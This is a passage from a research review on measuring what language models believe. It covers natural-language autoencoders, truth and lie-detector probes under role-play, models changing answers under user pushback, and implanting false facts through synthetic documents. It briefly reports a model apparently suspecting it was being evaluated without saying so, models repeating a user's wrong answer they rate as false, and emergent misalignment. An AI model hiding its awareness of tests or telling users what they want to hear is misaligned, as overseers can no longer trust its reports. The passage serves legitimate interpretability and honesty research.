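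Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They acknowledge that they can't check the results directly, because a model's beliefs are unobservable. Instead, they showed that the descriptions mention testing more often for evaluations than for real conversations, and less often after a rewrite makes an evaluation more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the verbalizer recovered the text from the activations and itself inferred that the text looked like a test.

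*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) reports tests that come closer to belief. In one, Qwen 3 8B had to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain more information than the model's answers about the text. But some of the accuracy may come from Claude, because in the original method the verbalizer first learns from summaries that Claude wrote, and Claude is much better than Qwen at some of these inferences.

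Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the method could identify when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They determined the cause by removing the hint and checking whether the answer changed. Improvements to the method that helped on most other tests didn't help on this one. They suggest that the hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

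### Making the subject model disagree

On ordinary facts, the subject model, the verbalizer and the answer key usually agree, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the verbalizer read the subject model's hidden states or used its own knowledge. Suppose the two models agree on 900 of 1,000 test statements. A verbalizer that ignores the hidden states and gives its own answer will match the subject model's belief 90% of the time, so it will outscore one that reads the belief correctly 80% of the time. On the 100 statements where the models disagree, though, the first verbalizer scores 0% and the second scores 80%.

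Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing on questions that the subject model and the verbalizer answer differently, and checking whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the subject model's hidden states. The text must also not reveal the subject model's belief. Using two copies of the subject model can meet both conditions. Copy A learns that a fictional bridge opened in 1931, while copy B and the verbalizer learn that it opened in 1952. Both copies then process the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931."

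| What the verbalizer relies on | Answer for copy A | Answer for copy B |
|---|---|---|
| The copy's belief | true | false |
| Its own belief | false | false |
| How plausible the sentence sounds | true | true |

Only a verbalizer that reads the belief gives different answers for different copies. The test would need many such facts, with each copy learning the true-sounding version of about half, so that a general tendency to say "true" for one copy couldn't produce the pattern. The researcher would also have to ask neutral questions in more than one response format to confirm that each copy holds its belief, because the shuffled biographies failed with yes-or-no questions. A probe on the same hidden states would show whether a failure came from the verbalizer.

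*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a bank of about 10,000 false facts, each with a true counterpart, that could supply the material for such a test. The subject model would have to learn the facts through training, because a verbalizer could recover them from a prompt.

Beliefs that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to read than ordinary ones. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle could detect a slight artificial push towards talking like a pirate before it was visible in the model's text, and they suspect that fine-tuning leaves a similar mark. Natural disagreements, such as those between models with different training cutoffs, would avoid this problem, but they are harder to use if the models come from different families. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states, its average accuracy on the six sets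 of questions was about 8%.

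## Whose belief is being read: role-play, conversation and implanted facts

Suppose a system prompt tells a chat model to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, and a user asks whether the Sun travels around the Earth. The model answers yes, as instructed, but a probe on its hidden states may also read "true". In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) reports that models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) labelled between 41% and 89% of the period's false beliefs as true when playing the scholar, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The readings of truth probes also shifted towards "true".

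The probe's reading has at least three possible explanations. The model may hold a different belief while it plays the scholar. The probe may track the scholar's belief, which the model has to represent to play the part. Or the probe may respond to how well a statement fits the text so far, including the instructions. All three explanations predict "true" for the claim about the Sun, so researchers need cases where their predictions differ.

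| Test | The model's belief changed | The probe reads the character's belief | The probe reads what fits the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone challenges the claim or ends the role-play | the model may keep the claim | the model drops the claim | the model drops the claim |
| A character privately believes a falsehood and has no instruction to voice it | "false" | "true" | no clear prediction |
| Instructions demand a wrong answer that nobody believes | "false" | "false" | "true" |

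The test in the first row can give evidence that a model's belief changed, but it can't rule out a change, because a belief that came from a prompt could disappear when the prompt is removed.

### Falsehoods the character would believe

Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 characters: ten real people, such as Thucydides and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that people of the time believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Both kinds are false today, so a probe that reads only the model's modern beliefs should give them similar scores.

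When a system prompt put Llama 3.3 70B in character, the probe's scores for errors from the character's period rose relative to its scores for other falsehoods. This happened for all 15 characters, and again after the researchers trained the model on 300 answers written in character. However, most of the relative rise came from a drop in the scores for other falsehoods, and the period's errors did not move into the range of true statements.

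The researchers measured changes in score on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. If the averages are −2 and 3, for example, a statement with a raw score of −1 is at 0.2. Training on the 300 answers raised the score of the period's errors by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. Their score may have been that high before training because the probe responds partly to how plausible a statement sounds.

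The researchers also tested whether the model would stand by a claim. They presented one of the period's errors as the model's own statement, reworded to suit the character, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama after three kinds of training. In character training, the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character, then practises describing itself in that role. The last row shows a model with "emergent misalignment", meaning that training on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, has made it misbehave more widely.

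| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows suggest that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it takes to be true, while deeper training begins to change both. After character training, the model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original. The last row is harder to compare with the others because it concerns different statements. Its figure of 0.28 covers only the two categories that changed most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them, while its other two figures cover 13 categories.

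A low rate of defence doesn't prove disbelief, because models also back down from things they know. The misaligned Llama model defended only 35% of ordinary true statements. The model trained on 300 answers defended 65% of the true statements its character would accept, which is a fairer comparison for that model, and 14% is still low beside it. The model often withdrew the claim while staying in role, so breaking character doesn't fully explain the low rate.

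The probe and the challenge agreed somewhat on individual statements. A statement with a probe score one standard deviation below average had about a 7% chance of being defended, compared with 27% for a statement one standard deviation above.

The evidence that the probe follows a particular character is weaker. In another version of the experiment, the prompt named no character but included 32 questions and answers about the character's life. When the researchers replaced these with details from other characters' lives, Llama's preference for the period's errors fell only from 0.88 to 0.67 in raw probe units, while Qwen 3 8B's fell from 1.18 to −0.27. The Llama figures also appear to come from layer 30, where the probe didn't separate true from false statements in a chat message.

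### Default belief

In these experiments the false statement appeared in the user's message, so the model may not have been willing to assert it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on falsehoods that models wrote themselves in character. To decide what counts as a lie when a model plays a flat-earther, they used the model's default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They asked each question five times under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and discarded questions that the assistant answered wrongly.

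Under this definition, a model that sincerely plays a flat-earther is lying. This departs from the usual meaning of the word, but the researchers defend it on safety grounds, because a user who reads the false answer may suffer the same harm regardless of why the model gave it. The definition also makes the question testable, because researchers can check whether a probe recovers what the assistant would have said, and they don't have to settle whether the character has beliefs of its own.

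The data set has 15 characters in three groups: people with false beliefs about the real world, such as astrologers; inhabitants of fictional worlds, such as a citizen of Oceania in *1984*; and historical figures, such as a medieval physician. Each of three models answered about 100 questions per character, once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 answers.

A probe can score well on these data just by recognising the prompt, because every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt. For example, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy says in one version that the Earth travels around the Sun and in the other that it doesn't. The prompt is the same in both versions, so the probe can distinguish them only by the answer.

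Three further tests set truth against something that often accompanies it.

- In the likelihood test, worked examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more likely continuation.
- In the character's-belief test, the prompt describes someone with a private false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", and says that she may or may not voice it.
- In the compliance test, the model must give a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

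The table shows the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It includes eight earlier probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat messages, and the researchers' own probe. Values near 0 mean the ranking is reversed.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
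| The same statements in chat messages | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (the response probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" (the follow-up probe) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
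| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One pair: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Facts, including answers that defy instructions (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The response probe and the follow-up probe, which Cooney and colleagues had used to detect lies, seemed to work well when the prompts differed but scored below chance when the prompt was the same. The probes had apparently relied heavily on the prompt, or on something that changed with it.

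The last two tests help choose between the explanations for the scholar of 1500. If the probes read the character's belief, they should rank Nora's wrong answer above the right one. Only the "Are you being deceptive?" probe did this, and its scores run backwards on most tests. Reversing them gives 0.80, 0.35, 0.36, 1.00 and 0.04, much like the other probes. In the compliance test, all the other earlier probes preferred the wrong answer with the right brackets. These probes seem to respond more to whether an answer follows the instructions than to whether the character believes it. But a rule about brackets is a narrow instruction, and playing a character involves much more.

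The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, and most of its advantage comes from its training data. A third of the examples are plain statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and another third are negated statements. In the rest, the system prompt tells the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, and the probe has to label the answer by whether it is factually correct. The model gave the wrong answer more than 99% of the two options' combined probability, so a probe that relied on how likely the answer was, or on whether it followed the instruction, would get these examples wrong.

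The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests were expected, because this training was designed around both. The score of 0.976 with the same character's prompt is more informative, since none of the training involved flat-earthers or phrenologists. The new probe also stayed at or above 0.900 on two Gemma models, though it may still fail on something nobody has tested. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 with the same character's prompt. Likelihood, the character's belief and compliance therefore can't explain all of the failures.

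*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports similar gaps. Probes that transferred well between several kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when models changed their answers to match a user's stated belief. They did equally badly when the user expected false claims, which made a true statement count as the lie. A single probe trained on all these kinds of data worked well, so the hidden states contained a usable signal that the narrower probes missed.

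These results don't establish that the new probe reads default belief. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so its default belief always matched the fact. Testing the probe on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would distinguish the two, because a probe for default belief should classify the assistant's wrong answers as true.

The new probe's success is also compatible with Ghosh's finding that probe scores change with the character the model plays. Playing a scholar could raise the scores of false statements past a cut-off but not above the scores of true statements, which would leave the AUROC unchanged.

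### Removing the truth direction

If the scholar's answer comes from a changed belief that the probe reads, then interfering with what the probe reads should change the answer. Ghosh tested this by removing the truth direction from the models' hidden states. This usually means subtracting each hidden state's component along that direction, much as Jang and colleagues removed unwanted directions from a probe. A probe along the truth direction can then no longer tell any statements apart.

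Removing the truth direction reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the role raised the share of the period's errors that a model calls true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%. A second probe, which read the hidden state where the model gives its answer, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer, but the direction it used accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

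So a probe can predict a model's answer very well without detecting what produces it. The role seems to affect both the probe's output and the answer, mostly by separate routes. This matters for the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, which requires the model to use a belief in producing its output. Marks and Tegmark had shown that pushing hidden states along a truth direction can change a model's answers, but this doesn't establish that the model normally relies on that direction. To show use, a researcher should also test how removing the direction affects the answers, in the same setting where the probe will serve as evidence, because a direction that matters for plain questions about cities may matter very little in role-play.

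The models' beliefs may still play a part in their answers. The same information may lie along other directions, or in a form that no linear probe can read, and the model could use it after the truth direction is removed. The results come from a forum post and cover only linear probes. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect of the role but less certain about the mechanism. If the results hold up, a reading of "true" during role-play is weak evidence that the model gives an answer because it believes that answer.

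### How nearby sentences move the reading

A probe's reading can change without any role-play, because each hidden state also contains information about the preceding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a probe's reading of one sentence depends on the sentence before it. In one example, a description of a picture, "Four children are playing in some water", is followed by "The children are wet." The model isn't given the picture, so the first sentence should raise the reading for the second. An unrelated sentence or a string of random characters should have no effect.

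For probes trained on single statements, irrelevant text had about as much effect as relevant text. One logistic regression probe for Llama 2 7B, tested on school science questions, gave correct statements an average probability of 0.50 on their own and 0.78 after supporting sentences. Unrelated sentences had about 90% of the effect of relevant ones, so they would typically shift a reading up or down by about 0.25. Training with supporting sentences made the readings more accurate, but unrelated sentences still had more than half the effect of relevant ones.

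The researchers also tested prompts containing claims the model should know are false. For example, a prompt might say that New York is not in the northern hemisphere, then ask whether its shortest day is in December. A model could accept the premise for the sake of the question or rely instead on what it learned in training. In its later layers, a version of OLMo trained to follow instructions was more likely than the base version to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflicted with its own assessment. A probe on a chat model may therefore show what would be true if the prompt were true, and a prompt that describes a scholar of 1500 supplies many such assumptions.

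When Schouten and colleagues pushed Llama 2 13B's hidden states for a supporting sentence towards "false", the probability the probe gave to the conclusion fell by up to about ten percentage points. This shows that the model makes some use of the truth direction when it relates one statement to the next. But they measured the effect with that same direction, not with the model's answers, so the finding doesn't conflict with Ghosh's. The models were small and are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

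### When the user speaks again

In conversation, the preceding text includes the model's own earlier answer and the user's reaction to it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models short factual questions and then sent one of four replies: repeating the question, agreeing with the answer, calling it wrong and giving a different wrong answer, or calling it wrong and giving the correct answer.

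The models changed their answers mainly when the user supplied an answer. In every main comparison, they corrected at least four times as many errors when the user gave the correct answer as when the user asked again or agreed. Further tests showed that the words "you are wrong" added little, since the models also corrected many errors when the user gave the correct answer without them. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the models corrected almost no errors and their correct answers became less stable.

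In Qwen 2.5 7B, four measures that researchers use for confidence moved differently in the same conversations.

- The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose.
- The average likelihood of the tokens in its answer often rose.
- A probe that Tran had trained on the first answers, and then left unchanged, rose when an answer stayed wrong and when it became correct. It fell when a correct answer became wrong.
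- P(True) hardly moved, except when the user suggested a wrong answer. Where the model then gave up a correct answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average.

Tran concludes that the probe's reading is associated with whether an answer persists, not whether it is true, because a measure of truth would not rise for an answer that is still wrong. This argument rules out a measure of truth but not a measure of belief, since a model might become surer of a wrong answer after repeating it. The reading might also rise simply because the answer already appears in the conversation. The pattern held for Qwen 2.5 7B on questions the probe had not seen in training and had some support from Llama 3 8B, but it did not hold up on four other models.

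The fall in P(True) suggests that a model can repeat a user's answer without believing it. P(True) normally refers to the answer the model has just given. If it did here, Qwen repeated the user's wrong answer and then rated it as almost certainly false. Someone who read only the answer would conclude that the user had changed the model's belief.

A model can consistently repeat a wrong answer and still drop it when allowed to abstain. Tran collected 81 wrong answers that Qwen repeated when asked again. Asking repeatedly, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them and starting a new chat fixed none, whereas giving the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. When the prompt allowed Qwen to abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times, so the option itself must have encouraged caution. Still, the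 result is a problem for any definition that infers belief from consistency, including default belief.

### Facts implanted on purpose

Researchers can't know what a model believed about an ordinary fact before they asked. They can instead give the model a new false belief and check which methods detect it. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, some were about earlier events, some were subtle technical errors, and some were absurd, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

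They compared three ways of implanting a fact. For prompting, they had another model write 20 convincing system prompts and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they altered selected weights to change what the model associates with a subject. For document training, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents from a world in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

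One set of tests checked whether the model used the implanted fact without being reminded of it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F should use 450 °F when writing software for a smart oven and account for the higher temperature when estimating what a bakery spends on equipment. In a second set, the researchers challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a text, or having another model argue against the fact for four turns.

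Slocum and colleagues also used two kinds of probe. The first was an ordinary truth probe trained on general-knowledge questions. They counted an implant as successful only if this probe classified the new fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that they had left alone. They trained a second probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. This probe could therefore use any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, whether the truths were implanted or not.

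| Test | Facts from a prompt | Facts from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | usually used | usually used |
| Challenge | often abandoned | usually kept, except some absurd ones |
| Ordinary truth probe | usually "true" | usually "true" |
| Stricter probe | usually detected as false | missed for all the later events and 3 of 5 earlier ones |

Direct editing did badly overall. It often changed one consequence of a fact without changing the others.

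The tests agreed most for plausible facts learned from documents. The model used and defended these facts, and neither probe could distinguish them from its other knowledge. This is about the strongest evidence available that a model believes something. The result is least surprising for events after the training data ended, because the model had no contrary information and often already treated the false version as plausible.

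The tests gave conflicting results for facts supplied in a prompt. The model acted on the fact and the ordinary probe classified it as true, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model had not changed its belief. But the model may have believed the fact and given it up because the prompt was its only support. Someone who learns something from a single source should also give it up on hearing that the source was wrong, even if they had believed it. Either way, an ordinary probe can't distinguish a fact that depends on one prompt from a fact the model has learned.

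Detection by the stricter probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves an implanted fact either. The researchers examined one of these probes and found that it relied on some features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and others that respond to how normal a text seems. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected a trace of their style. The implanted true facts were meant to guard against this, but the documents about them may have expressed less surprise.

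Even training can give a belief to a character rather than to the model as a whole. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believes some claim X "even though X is false". Afterwards, the model acted as though it believed X only when its system prompt called it Qwen3. The effect was weaker for beliefs that would harm the user.

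This complicates the idea of default belief, because the ordinary assistant is also a character that a prompt can call up. "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are Qwen3" both seem neutral, yet this model could give opposite answers under them, and so have opposite default beliefs. Anyone reporting a model's default belief therefore has to say which prompt defined it, and should check whether other neutral prompts give the same answer.
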